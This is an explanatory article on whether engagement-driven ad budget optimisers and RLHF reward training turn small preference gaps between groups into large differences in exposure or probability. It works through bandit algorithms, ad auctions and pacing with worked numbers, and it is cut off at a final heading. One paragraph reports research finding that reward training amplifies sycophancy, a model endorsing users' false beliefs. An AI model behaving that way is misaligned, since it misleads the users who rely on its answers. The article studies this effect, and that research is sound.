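# Do engagement-driven budget optimisers and reward optimisation amplify small differences between groups?

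## What is being divided, which groups are meant, and how amplification is measured

A budget optimiser is a tool that advertising platforms use to divide one campaign's money automatically among several ads or audiences, largely according to how people respond to them. Reward optimisation is a stage in training a language model in which developers adjust the model until its answers score well on a measure learned from human judgements. Both processes use many people's reactions to divide something, money in the first case and probability in the second. An option that people slightly favour may end up with slightly more than the others or with much more, and this difference matters most when the options represent groups of people.

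Suppose a wedding photographer pays for two Instagram ads from a single $1,000 budget. The ads are identical except that the couple in the first has light skin and the couple in the second has dark skin. The first ad gets 22 likes per hundred viewers and the second gets 20. With no optimiser, each ad gets $500. An optimiser might give the first ad $620, or $900, turning a difference of two likes per hundred viewers into a large difference in how often people of each complexion appear. These numbers are invented, but *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (Sehgal and Svirsky, 2024) reports similar like rates of 23.1% and 20.7% for photographs of this kind. In an exploratory test, roughly 64% of a shared budget went to the lighter-skinned models.

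### The budget optimiser and RLHF

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its budget optimiser in the developer document *Advantage Campaign Budget*. The tool distributes a campaign's money in real time across "ad sets", which are bundles of ads with a common audience and schedule. It therefore divides money between individual ads only if the advertiser puts each ad in its own set. An advertiser can switch the tool off and budget each ad set by hand, or leave it on and give an ad set a spending cap or a minimum, though Meta promises only its best effort to reach the minimum. Meta encourages advertisers to leave it on. According to *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App* (Mahon, 2025), the shared budget is one of three automatic features that a sales or app campaign must use before Meta labels it "Advantage+ ON".

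Theorists call each option available to such a tool an arm, after the lever on a slot machine. A bandit algorithm is a rule that repeatedly picks an arm, records the result, and shifts later picks towards arms that did well. An ad's engagement rate is the fraction of people shown it who respond in a way the platform counts, such as a like or a click. The gap between two arms is the difference between their true average results, here two percentage points. Nobody can observe the gap directly, because the platform has only counts of likes and views, which vary by chance.

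Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is currently the dominant method for training language models on people's preferences, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which describes it in four steps. Raters compare possible answers to a prompt. The developers combine the judgements where several raters saw the same answers. They use the result to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This adjustment changes the model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. The total probability is fixed, like the campaign's budget, so raising it for one answer leaves less for the others.

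Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the two scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85; if 51% do, they differ by about 0.04. The scores thus preserve the size of the majority. In the last step, developers usually apply a KL penalty of strength β, which penalises moving away from the reference model, the language model before reward training. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the reciprocal, so a larger β means stronger optimisation there.

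### Three meanings of "group"

In the photographer's campaign, the groups consist of the people depicted in the ads, who take no part in the process. Viewers react to their pictures, and the optimiser moves money based on those reactions. Those depicted could lose exposure, and later perhaps work, since a photograph that earns fewer likes costs the advertiser more per like.

Much of the research on advertising is instead about who does and does not see an ad. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which users see an ad, within the audience the advertiser allowed. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, call delivery skewed when an ad reaches some demographic groups disproportionately although the advertiser wanted a balanced audience. They name three main causes: the platform's predictions of who will find an ad relevant, competition between advertisers that makes some users more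 expensive to reach, and real differences in how often groups engage. Competition can skew an audience even when every group likes the ad equally well. The budget can also affect who sees an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an audit of Facebook, kept the ad and the targeted audience constant and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The higher the budget, the smaller the share of men among those who saw the ad. A skewed audience is therefore not by itself evidence of an amplified preference.

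In RLHF, the groups are the people whose preferences train the model. Coyne considers a pool of raters in which a majority and a minority have very different preferences, and argues that the right treatment of the minority depends on the raters' role. If they are there to extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers had no time for, disagreement is noise, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. If they serve as evidence of what a community thinks, the aim is to estimate the spread of opinion, and a model that reproduces only the majority's view gets it wrong. If they have authority as representatives of the public, the question is what treatment is fair, and majority rule is a common but disputed starting point.

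Two of these meanings can apply to a single campaign. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) draws on earlier measurements in which ads picturing White men reached an audience that was 72% White, and ads picturing Black men reached one that was 45% White. Where delivery works this way, spending unequally on two photographs also gives two groups of viewers unequal access to the ad.

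### One choice for everybody, or a choice for each user

An allocator can choose one option for everyone or a separate option for each person, and a small difference grows differently in the two cases. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) give an example of each in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*. In the first, a website promotes the same music album to every visitor on its front page. A bandit algorithm learns which album draws the most clicks and keeps displaying it, even if other albums are almost as good, so the most common taste determines what everyone sees. In the second, a personalised news feed can learn which type of article each reader is most likely to open and recommend only that type, so readers no longer see the full range of their interests.

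Two equally large groups of readers might differ slightly in taste, with the first giving 55% of its clicks to sport and 45% to politics, and the second doing the reverse. An algorithm that picks each group's favourite topic would show the first group only sport and the second only politics, turning a ten-point difference in taste into a hundred-point difference in exposure. The totals would still look balanced, because sport and politics would each fill half of all the pages served. If the algorithm instead chose one topic for everybody and the first group were slightly larger, sport would fill every page.

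An ad campaign involves both situations, because the budget optimiser sets one division of money for the whole campaign while ad delivery picks an audience for each ad. Standard RLHF is closer to the front page, because one reward model and one policy serve everybody. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 wanted concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones, and trained a single simple reward model on all their comparisons. It agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3% of the time. When the researchers clustered the comparisons and trained a reward model for each cluster, these figures rose to 63.5% and 73.1%. They interpret this as a majority prevailing over minorities. But each taste had the same number of raters, and the pooled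 model was right in only 46.9% of cases overall, which is worse than chance. The result is better evidence that pooling incompatible tastes produces a poor reward model than that it favours the largest group.

### The baselines

Claiming that a system amplifies a difference means comparing its output with some other division. The simplest comparison is an equal split, which is roughly what the photographer gets with the optimiser off. A more demanding comparison is a split proportional to the engagement rates, which gives the first ad 22/(22 + 20), or 52.4%, of the money. Only a share above that counts as amplification in the strict sense.

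Whether a result counts as amplification can depend on the comparison chosen. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* describes a hypothetical employer who runs 100 otherwise identical ads, 51 picturing White men and 49 picturing Black men. If the audience is 72% White for the first group of ads and 45% White for the second, the overall audience is 58.77% White, which the paper presents as an example of algorithmic amplification. But with fifty ads of each kind, the audience would still be 58.5% White. The slight imbalance in the pictures therefore accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point. Nearly all the rest of the skew comes from the delivery system, which departs much further from an even audience for ads picturing White men than for ads picturing Black men.

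Wang and colleagues put the proportional baseline into a formula. Each arm a should receive the share

π(a) = f(μ_a) / Σ f(μ_a′)

where μ_a is the arm's average result, the sum runs over all the arms, and f is a "merit function" that the designer chooses. If f leaves the engagement rate as it is, the formula gives the 52.4% above. A steeper f favours the better arm more strongly, and an infinitely steep one leads back to the ordinary bandit algorithm, where the winner takes everything. So "in proportion to merit" has no definite meaning until someone decides how fast merit grows with the engagement rate.

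For language models, the counterpart is a model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of people's preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference matching in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their example of a failure, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model's answers favour apples by 90% to 10%. In their extreme case, 51% of raters prefer one answer, the developers maximise the reward with no penalty, and the model gives the majority's answer every time. Equal and proportional baselines differ more when there are more options. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, with support for four policies at 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. An equal split would give the leading policy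 25% and a proportional split would give it 55%, so a model that gives it 99% exceeds both baselines.

If the rates stay at 22% and 20%, a photographer who wants only likes should put the entire budget behind the first ad. At equal prices, a thousand views would then bring 220 likes, compared with 210 from an equal split and 210.5 from a proportional one. Matching either baseline is therefore not an optimiser's goal, and a tool can amplify a difference while doing exactly what the advertiser asked.

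Shapira and colleagues instead use the model before reward training as their baseline. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, and count it as amplified when reward training makes it more frequent. This measure can disagree with the proportional one. Suppose a model gives some answer 10% of the time before reward training and 50% of the time afterwards, and 70% of raters prefer that answer. The answer has been amplified relative to the earlier model, but it is still below its proportional share of 70%.

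### The amplification exponent

One number can express how far a division departs from proportion. If two options have underlying rates r_A and r_B and receive shares s_A and s_B, the amplification exponent is the power k for which

s_A / s_B = (r_A / r_B)^k

For the photographer's ads, the ratio of rates is 22/20, or 1.1. At k = 1, the shares have the same ratio, a split of about 52/48. At k = 5, the ratio of shares rises to 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, a split of about 62/38.

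| k | Share of the ad with a 22% rate | Share of the ad with a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The formula has precedents in research on elections and behaviour. In two-party elections under first-past-the-post, the ratio of seats is often close to the cube of the ratio of votes, so 52% of the vote yields about 56% of the seats. Behavioural researchers use the same form, called the generalised matching law, to describe how humans and animals divide effort among options. In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) calls behaviour undermatching when the exponent is below 1, overmatching when it is above 1, and greedy when it is very large. (Kubanek writes the exponent as β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) In simulations of 9,000 choice problems,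 strictly proportional division obtained on average about 90% of the greatest possible gain after a single look at each option. This gives some support to the proportional baseline as a sensible policy, particularly where extra effort on one option brings diminishing returns.

The exponent k only describes a division after the fact, and a platform need not have it as a setting. A bandit algorithm keeps moving money as results arrive, so k for the same two ads may be near 0 in the first hour and 20 a week later.

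Solving for the exponent gives k = ln(s_A/s_B) / ln(r_A/r_B), which is undefined when the two rates are equal because the denominator is zero. If an optimiser sent 62% of the money to one of two equally popular ads, it would have created a difference where none existed, and no value of k can express that. The exponent is also unstable when the gap between the rates is small. A 62/38 split implies a k of about 5 if the rates are 22% and 20%, but about 20 if they are 20.5% and 20%. With a thousand views per ad, the standard error of a measured two-point gap is about 1.8 points, so a sample that size cannot distinguish these two cases or even establish which ad people like better.

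Comparing advertising with language models requires even more care. Slocum and colleagues derive an exponent of 1/β for a policy trained to its optimum, so k follows from a setting that the developers chose. For a budget optimiser, k only summarises the spending. The rates also differ in kind, because two ads' engagement rates could both rise, while a 70% preference for one of two answers fixes the other at 30%. If a campaign and a language model both showed an exponent of 10, their outcomes would be analogous, but the mechanisms behind them could have nothing in common.

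## How a bandit algorithm turns a small gap into a large share

A bandit algorithm chooses an ad for each viewer using only the responses of earlier viewers. If it always shows the ad with the better record, a few lucky likes can make it settle on the worse ad, but if it keeps showing both, it loses likes that the better ad would have earned. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the average number of likes lost compared with showing the best ad every time. Each view of the worse ad adds the gap between the two ads' like rates to the regret, so an algorithm can keep regret low over a long campaign only by showing that ad very few times.

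The examples below use the like rates that Sehgal and Svirsky report for photographs of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned models, 23.1% and 20.7%, a gap of 2.4 points. A split in proportion to these rates would be 52.7% to 47.3%. "Better" and "worse" refer only to likes. The examples assume that every view costs the same, which the auctions and pacing of a real platform do not guarantee.

### Five rules for choosing the next ad

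Greedy choice shows each ad once and from then on shows whichever has the higher average, picking at random when the averages are equal. If the worse ad gets a like first, its average stays above zero, while the better ad's average stays at zero because it is never shown again. Nearly every view then goes to the worse ad. The first ad to get a like wins in this way unless both get one on their first view, which happens in about 5% of campaigns. The worse ad wins about 47% of the time. Over many campaigns, greedy choice therefore divides the views almost in proportion to the like rates, although nearly all the views in each campaign go to one ad. A longer trial period makes the choice more accurate, but after 500 views of each ad the worse one would still be ahead about 18% of the time.

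Epsilon-greedy assigns a fraction ε of the views at random and uses greedy choice for the rest. With two ads and an ε of 10%, the worse ad ends up with 5% of the views, which corresponds to an amplification exponent of about 27. Its share is 5% whether it trails by two points or by twenty, because the gap affects only how long the split takes to settle. The random views let the algorithm recover from an early mistake, but slowly, because an ad that gets only random views needs twenty thousand campaign views to reach a thousand of its own. Some versions reduce ε over time, which shrinks the worse ad's share towards zero.

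Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each ad's average and show the ad with the highest total. In the version that Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, analyse, the total for ad a at view t is

average_a + √(ρ ln(t − 1) / N_a)

where N_a is the number of views the ad has had and ρ controls the amount of exploration. The standard choice, called UCB1, is ρ = 2. After a thousand views split evenly, each bonus is about 17 percentage points, seven times the gap, so the gap hardly affects the choice. The bonuses shrink as views accumulate, and the split tilts until the worse ad's larger bonus makes up for its lower average. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that when the gap Δ is of the order of √(ln n / n), the better ad's share of n views approaches the value λ that solves

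1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = Δ √(n / (ρ ln n))

Under UCB1, this equation gives the worse of the two photographs about 43% of the first thousand views, 29% of the first 15,000 and 3.2% of the first million. These figures are approximate because the real shares converge slowly.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each ad's possible like rates. For an ad with S likes and F views without a like, the distribution is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which starts flat between 0% and 100% and narrows around the observed rate as data arrive. For every view, the algorithm draws one random rate from each ad's distribution and shows the ad with the higher draw. An ad's chance of getting the next view therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the better ad. If each ad has had 500 views and the observed rates match the true ones, that probability is about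 82% for the better ad, so it gets about 82% of the next views. At 4,650 views each, it would get 99.7%. The gap is 2.4 percentage points in both cases, but the better ad gets a larger share in the second because the evidence for the gap is much stronger.

Exponential weights gives ad a the share

p_a = w_a e^(η G_a) / Σ_b w_b e^(η G_b)

where w_a is the ad's starting weight, G_a is its score, η sets how strongly the shares respond to the scores, and the sum runs over all the ads. With two ads and equal starting weights, the ratio of their shares is e^(η(G₁ − G₂)). The outcome depends on what the score measures.

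If the score is the ad's average like rate, a version known as softmax, the split settles at a fixed level. With η = 10 the photographs end up at 56% and 44%, and with η = 100 at 92% and 8%. If the score is the total number of likes the ad would have earned had it been shown at every view so far, which the algorithm has to estimate, the split keeps widening. With η = 0.01 and no chance variation, it reaches 56% to 44% after a thousand views and 92% to 8% after ten thousand. After a hundred thousand, the worse ad would get fewer than one view in ten billion. Practical versions often add some random exploration to prevent this.

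A language model trained to its optimum under a KL penalty follows the same formula. The possible answers replace the ads, the reference model's probabilities replace the starting weights, the reward model's scores replace G, and 1/β replaces η. An answer's score does not accumulate across uses, so the result resembles softmax, where the split stays fixed.

Exponential weights divides views according to the differences between scores, not their ratios. If two ads had like rates of 2.31% and 2.07%, the ratio of those rates would be the same as for the two photographs, but softmax with η = 100 would divide the ads' views only 56 to 44. The formula produces a constant amplification exponent k only when the scores are logarithms of the rates and η = k, because e^(k ln r) = r^k.

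### The Lai–Robbins result

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how quickly any reliable algorithm can abandon a worse arm. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, give the formal statement. It applies to "consistent" algorithms, those for which the expected number of views of a worse arm grows more slowly than any power of the total n, whatever the arms' true rates are. This condition excludes a rule such as "always show the first ad", which is perfect in some campaigns and useless in others. For every consistent algorithm, as n grows,

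lim inf E[N_worse] / ln n ≥ 1 / KL

where N_worse is the number of views the worse arm receives. KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which also gives the KL penalty its name. For an ad with like rate p competing against one with rate q, it is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a refined form of UCB, reach this limit, so in the long run a good algorithm gives the worse arm about ln(n)/KL of n trials.

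Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the bound by comparing the real campaign with a hypothetical one. The two are identical except that the worse ad's true rate is raised to slightly above 23.1% in the hypothetical campaign, so a good algorithm would have to give that ad nearly all the views there. Only responses to that ad can distinguish the two campaigns, and each view of it adds an average of KL units of evidence. An algorithm that neglected the ad in the hypothetical campaign would lose a number of likes proportional to n, so the chance of doing so must fall almost as fast as 1/n. Making the chance that small takes about ln n units of evidence, and therefore about ln(n)/KL views of the ad.

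For the photographs, p = 0.207 and q = 0.231, so

KL = 0.207 ln(0.207/0.231) + 0.793 ln(0.793/0.769) ≈ 0.00166

The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the worse ad gets roughly 8,300 of a million views, or 0.8%. For ten million views the logarithm is 16.1, and the worse ad gets about 9,700 views, or 0.1%. Amplification therefore grows with the budget even if viewers' tastes stay the same, with the exponent k rising from about 44 at a million views to 63 at ten million.

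| Total views | Worse ad's share, Lai–Robbins formula | Worse ad's share, UCB1 by Kalvit and Zeevi's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 39% (not reliable) | 29% |
| 100,000 | 6.9% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

When the gap is small, KL is roughly the square of the gap divided by twice the variance of a single response. Halving the gap therefore gives the worse ad about four times as many views, raising its total from 8,300 to about 33,000, which is still only 3.3% of a million.

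The Lai–Robbins result concerns an average over many possible campaigns. Han (2026) proves in *Thompson sampling* that the same count also describes a typical campaign when the algorithm models results as normally distributed. If one arm is strictly worse, the ratio of its actual trials to the formula's number approaches 1.

### Why the formula fails for short campaigns

The formula holds only as the number of views, n, becomes very large. For a campaign of 5,000 views, it gives the worse ad about 5,100, more than the campaign contains. For 15,000 views, it gives the worse ad about 5,800, or 39%, which looks plausible but may be inaccurate.

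At 15,000 views, a simple rule can also do better than the supposed minimum. Suppose it shows each photograph 1,500 times and then gives the remaining 12,000 views to the leader. The worse ad leads after the first 3,000 views in about 5.6% of campaigns, so on average it receives around 2,200 views, or 14%. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to how an algorithm behaves as campaigns grow without limit.

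Garivier and colleagues describe three phases. At first an algorithm divides the trials almost equally, so regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows once there are enough observations to reveal differences, and the logarithmic formula applies only after that. They note that many applications may never reach this last phase. In their simulation, Thompson sampling chose among six arms with success rates from 0.5% to 5%, and its average regret over 500 runs stayed below the Lai–Robbins "lower bound" unless the number of trials was extremely large. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) contains a similar warning that the bound is of little use over a finite period when some arms are very close to the best.

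An ordinary test, which splits the views evenly and compares the ads at the end, would need about 4,650 views per ad, or 9,300 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. In a campaign of 15,000 views, a bandit algorithm would therefore allocate more than half the budget before even an evenly split test could reliably identify the better ad.

Mistakes from this early period can last. Fan and Glynn show that when an algorithm optimised for low average regret gives a worse arm far too many trials, it is usually because the best arm had a run of bad luck near the start. The algorithm then rarely tries that arm again, so it gets few new results to correct the arm's low average. Good luck for a worse arm does less harm, because the algorithm keeps trying that arm and its average soon falls.

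Campaigns of this kind are rare, but not as rare as you would expect from the average. For normally distributed results, the probability that the second-best arm receives more than x trials falls roughly as 1/x. It falls somewhat faster for yes-or-no results such as likes. For the two photographs, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives roughly 1/x^1.13, leaving out constant factors. Fan and Glynn also show that an algorithm can make such failures rarer by exploring more, but the worse arm then gets more views in ordinary campaigns.

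### Identical ads and very small gaps

If two ads are equally popular, every split between them earns the same number of likes on average, so minimising regret does not require an even split. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated this case with two arms that had the same success rate, running 20,000 experiments of 10,000 pulls each. The first arm's share of pulls clustered around one half under UCB1, but ranged from almost zero to almost 100% under Thompson sampling. They call this "incomplete learning", because the algorithm may never collect enough data on one arm to establish that the two are equal.

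Their Theorem 3 covers only the two extremes. Both arms give a reward with the same probability q, and the algorithm is Thompson sampling with the Beta distributions described above. As the number of pulls grows:

- if q = 0, the first arm's share converges in distribution to 1/2;
- if q = 1, it converges in distribution to the uniform distribution on [0, 1], so every split is equally likely.

The proof shows how the imbalance arises when every viewer likes both ads. If the first ad has had n₁ views and the second n₂, the first gets the next view with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). After nine views of the first and one of the second, this is 10/12, or 83%. Nine likes out of nine are stronger evidence of a high like rate than one out of one, so the ad that is ahead tends to pull further ahead. If nobody likes either ad, the probability becomes (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), or 17% in the same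 example. The ad with more views has failed more often, so the algorithm favours the other one and the split returns to even.

Real like rates lie between these extremes, where Kalvit and Zeevi have simulations but no proof. The simulations suggest that the distribution of splits flattens quickly as q moves away from zero. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) overstates their theorem by describing it as a proof for all equal success rates. It also reports its own simulation of two identical arms, with 10,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each, in which the distribution of each arm's share across runs again looked close to uniform.

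Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, study this middle range, where gaps are of order 1/√n or smaller, including zero, and n trials are too few to identify the best arm with confidence. They prove that, in the limit, many versions of Thompson sampling divide the trials the same way as the Gaussian version. The result covers yes-or-no rewards with success rates strictly between 0 and 1, under technical conditions that include a short initial period of random assignment in fixed shares. It also covers a method that resamples past results instead of using a Beta distribution.

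Han proves that in the Gaussian version, when several arms tie for best, their shares approach a random split rather than a fixed one. The two results make it unlikely that lopsided splits occur only when everybody likes everything. Han says a complete account for yes-or-no rewards is still an open problem.

Kalvit and Zeevi prove that UCB's split, by contrast, approaches 50/50 whenever the gap is much smaller than √(ln n / n), which is about 3 percentage points for 10,000 views and 0.4 for a million. An advertiser with two equally good photographs could therefore see a nearly even split on one platform and a very uneven one on another, solely because the platforms use different algorithms.

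The split can also change direction during a campaign. Wager and Xu (2021), in *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments*, study a simplified problem in which the algorithm has to learn about only one arm. They prove that under a version of Thompson sampling that initially assumes almost nothing about the arms, the probability of choosing the best arm can swing between very high and very low values. A rule whose shares respond more smoothly to the data avoids these swings, but it abandons a bad arm too slowly when the gap is large, so reducing the instability can also slow the search for a good ad.

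A lopsided split in one campaign therefore does not prove that viewers preferred one ad. If the splits for two identical ads are roughly uniform, one ad will get at least 70% of the views in 60% of campaigns, and at least 90% in 20% of them. The like rates measured in such a campaign are also less reliable than the usual test assumes. In Han's simulations of two tied arms, 95% of the standardised errors in a measured average fell between −2.57 and 1.90, rather than between −1.96 and 1.96. An ordinary confidence interval is then too narrow, and the measured rate is more often too low than too high.

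Repeating the campaign helps rule out luck, because chance favours each ad equally often. If the splits are uniformly distributed, the average share over 50 independent campaigns has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Luck in the allocation would then be a poor explanation if photographs of one group averaged 65%. This requires the campaigns to be independent. If the platform carries what it learned from one campaign into the next, the same chance result could recur in all 50.

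### A bandit in commercial use

*Comparison Lift* (Geng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit tool that the Chinese online retailer JD.com offers to advertisers for testing several ads and target audiences together. Because the audiences can overlap, the tool first divides them into separate groups of users. Within each group it runs Thompson sampling on clicks, starting from a flat Beta distribution for every ad and updating about every ten minutes. It subtracts the cost of showing an ad from the value of the clicks, so a cheaper ad can beat one with a higher click rate.

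Advertisers ran 1,547 tests between May 2019 and the end of June 2020. The average test lasted 5.2 days and compared 2.4 ads and 3.8 audiences. In one test, Samsung tried three ads on two audiences. The best combination had a click rate of 3.94%, almost twice the 2.0% of the worst, and it received most of the traffic. The tool estimated a 99.91% probability that it really was the best.

Geng and colleagues estimate that the best option had a click rate 46% higher on average than an advertiser would have got by picking one of the tested options at random. They also estimate that the tests themselves produced 27% more clicks than an even split between the ads would have. They calculated the second figure by hypothetically dividing the same users equally among the ads and applying the click rates measured in the test, without running evenly split campaigns.

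Both estimates probably overstate the benefit in a typical test. They include only tests in which the leading option had more than a 90% probability of being best and every combination had at least 1,000 views, which favours tests with large differences. Chance also inflates the highest measured rate, on average. The possible gain is far lower when the gap is as small as the one between the two photographs. Showing only the better ad, instead of splitting views evenly, would raise the number of likes by only 5.5% but cut the worse ad's share of views from half to zero.

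The tool notifies the advertiser when an option passes the 90% mark, but many advertisers' tests end sooner. Geng and colleagues report that some advertisers check the results early and stop, while others run out of budget. Across all the tests, the leading option had on average a 73.7% probability of being the best when the test ended. The advertiser can then copy the leading option into a regular campaign with a single click.

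## How an ad platform decides where a campaign's money goes

An advertiser using JD.com's tool tests several ads before deciding which to run. On Meta, testing and spending happen together. Whenever a user could see an ad, Meta's system predicts how that person would respond to each candidate and holds an auction. A campaign's money goes wherever its ads win. The budget optimiser adjusts how much each ad set spends in these auctions.

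### One impression

Suppose a user opens Instagram and the feed has room for one ad. Showing an ad to a user once is called an impression. *GRACE*, by Fang, Huang and colleagues at Meta (2026), explains that large ad systems narrow down the candidate ads in stages. Target matching removes every ad whose advertiser has excluded this user, for instance by country or age. Fast retrieval models then pick a much smaller set, and slower, more accurate ranking models score the remaining ads. An ad can therefore miss an impression before the auction because a retrieval model did not select it.

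Instagram lists three ingredients of the "total value score" that decides the auction, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as liking the ad or visiting a website. The quality score reflects feedback from people who view or hide the ad, and is lower for ads with faults such as sensational language. The ad with the highest total wins.

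Suppose Meta correctly predicts the two photographs' like rates of 23.1% and 20.7%, bids 10 cents per like for both and gives each a quality score worth half a cent. The ad showing lighter skin then has a total value of 2.81 cents, and the ad showing darker skin has 2.57 cents. Only the ad showing lighter skin would beat a rival with a total value of 2.7 cents.

The auction amplifies a small difference in predictions only when many rivals have totals close to the ad's own. If the strongest rival's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 cents, the two ads win 28.1% and 25.7% of the auctions they enter, a split of about 52 to 48. If the range is instead 2.5 to 2.9 cents, they win 77.5% and 17.5%, a split of about 82 to 18.

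The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid in a second-price auction, as *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) explains. If Meta charged just enough to beat the rival's 2.7 cents, the lighter-skinned ad would pay about 9.5 cents per like. The darker-skinned ad would have to pay 10.6 cents to win, more than its bid. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this advantage as a subsidy for ads the platform predicts will be relevant.

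### One campaign budget

Advertisers on Meta usually set a budget and leave the bidding to the platform. With Advantage campaign budget, formerly called campaign budget optimisation, they set one daily or lifetime budget for the whole campaign and choose a bid strategy that applies to every ad set. They can aim for the lowest cost per result with no cap, limit the bid or the cost, or require a minimum return on spending. Meta also requires all ad sets under automatic bidding to have the same optimisation goal, which makes their results comparable.

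Meta still allocates some money automatically when this tool is off. Ads in the same ad set share its budget, and Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes pacing as a process that "automatically allocates budgets to different ads". If a photographer puts both pictures in one ad set, Meta decides the split whether the tool is on or off. Each picture is guaranteed its own budget only if the photographer puts them in separate ad sets and doesn't use a campaign budget.

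### How this differs from a bandit algorithm

Unlike a textbook bandit algorithm, Meta's models can predict how people will respond to an ad before anyone has seen it, because they are trained on data from other ads and users' past behaviour. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying the inputs include the ad's content and the time of day. A new photograph can therefore start with an advantage based on how people responded to similar pictures.

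In *Impression Share Prediction*, Malmir, Nassif and colleagues at Meta (2026) give some idea of how much the predictions matter. They used about five weeks of data on 150 candidate ranking models to forecast how each would divide impressions among optimisation goals, such as clicks and video views. Compared with always guessing the average division, using a model's distribution of scores and the goals it covered reduced the forecast error by 43%, using the remaining budgets and the state of pacing reduced it by 25%, and using all of this information reduced it by 49%. They also note that two models with the same score on a standard accuracy measure can divide impressions very differently. Their data concern goals rather than individual ads, but the same mechanism could shift money between two photographs after a model update, even if viewers' tastes had not changed.

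As responses arrive, the models revise their predictions. Meta labels an ad set "Learning" while delivery is still unstable, and Jon Loomer's *Stuck in the Learning Phase* gives about 50 results a week as the target for leaving this phase. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* says its automated bidding takes up to around 50 conversions or three conversion cycles. A conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser values, and a conversion cycle is the time between a click and the conversion that follows. Fifty results are too few to detect a small gap. If two ads had 50 likes each, the ratio of their measured like rates would have a standard error of about 18%, which is larger than the 12% difference between the true rates of the two photographs. When the learning phase ends, the split may still depend more on the initial predictions and luck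 than on what viewers of these ads preferred.

The allocator also optimises for results per dollar, not per view. If a thousand views cost $10 for the lighter-skinned ad and $8 for the darker-skinned ad, the darker-skinned ad gets fewer likes per view but more per dollar (26, against 23 for the lighter-skinned ad).

The advertiser's goal determines what counts as a result. In Meta's *Bidding overview*, the "post engagement" goal includes likes, comments, shares and link clicks, while other goals count only link clicks or app installations. For an advertiser who wants sales, Meta multiplies the predicted click rate by the predicted chance of a purchase after a click. *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that likes can affect this calculation too. The standard model treated a like and a tap on the ad's button as the same kind of click, although taps led to conversions nearly four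 times as often. It therefore overestimated the value of likes, and ads with inflated scores could displace ads that would have sold more. Meta has since deployed separate estimates for the two kinds of click, which raised conversions per click by 2.8%. A preference that viewers express only through likes should now have less influence on sales campaigns.

Pacing spreads the budget over time. Under Meta's default, "standard" pacing, the system enters an ad in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid during the day. A common method multiplies every bid by a number between 0 and 1. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) gives the example of a bidder with $10 to spend who values each win at $5. The bidder wins six auctions by bidding the full $5 until the money runs out, but seven by bidding less throughout the period. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*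 (2021) describes this kind of pacing as Facebook's default, with a control algorithm that lowers the multiplier when spending runs ahead of schedule and raises it when spending falls behind. With a campaign budget, Meta paces the campaign as a whole instead of each ad set.

Each further result from the same ad tends to cost more. AdvertiseMint, an advertising agency, relays Meta's explanation that the system buys the cheapest results first and moves on to more expensive ones as the budget grows. These rising costs are a reason to divide the budget between ads even when the better one is known. A textbook bandit problem lacks that reason, because the thousandth pull of an arm is worth as much on average as the first.

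### Equalising marginal cost

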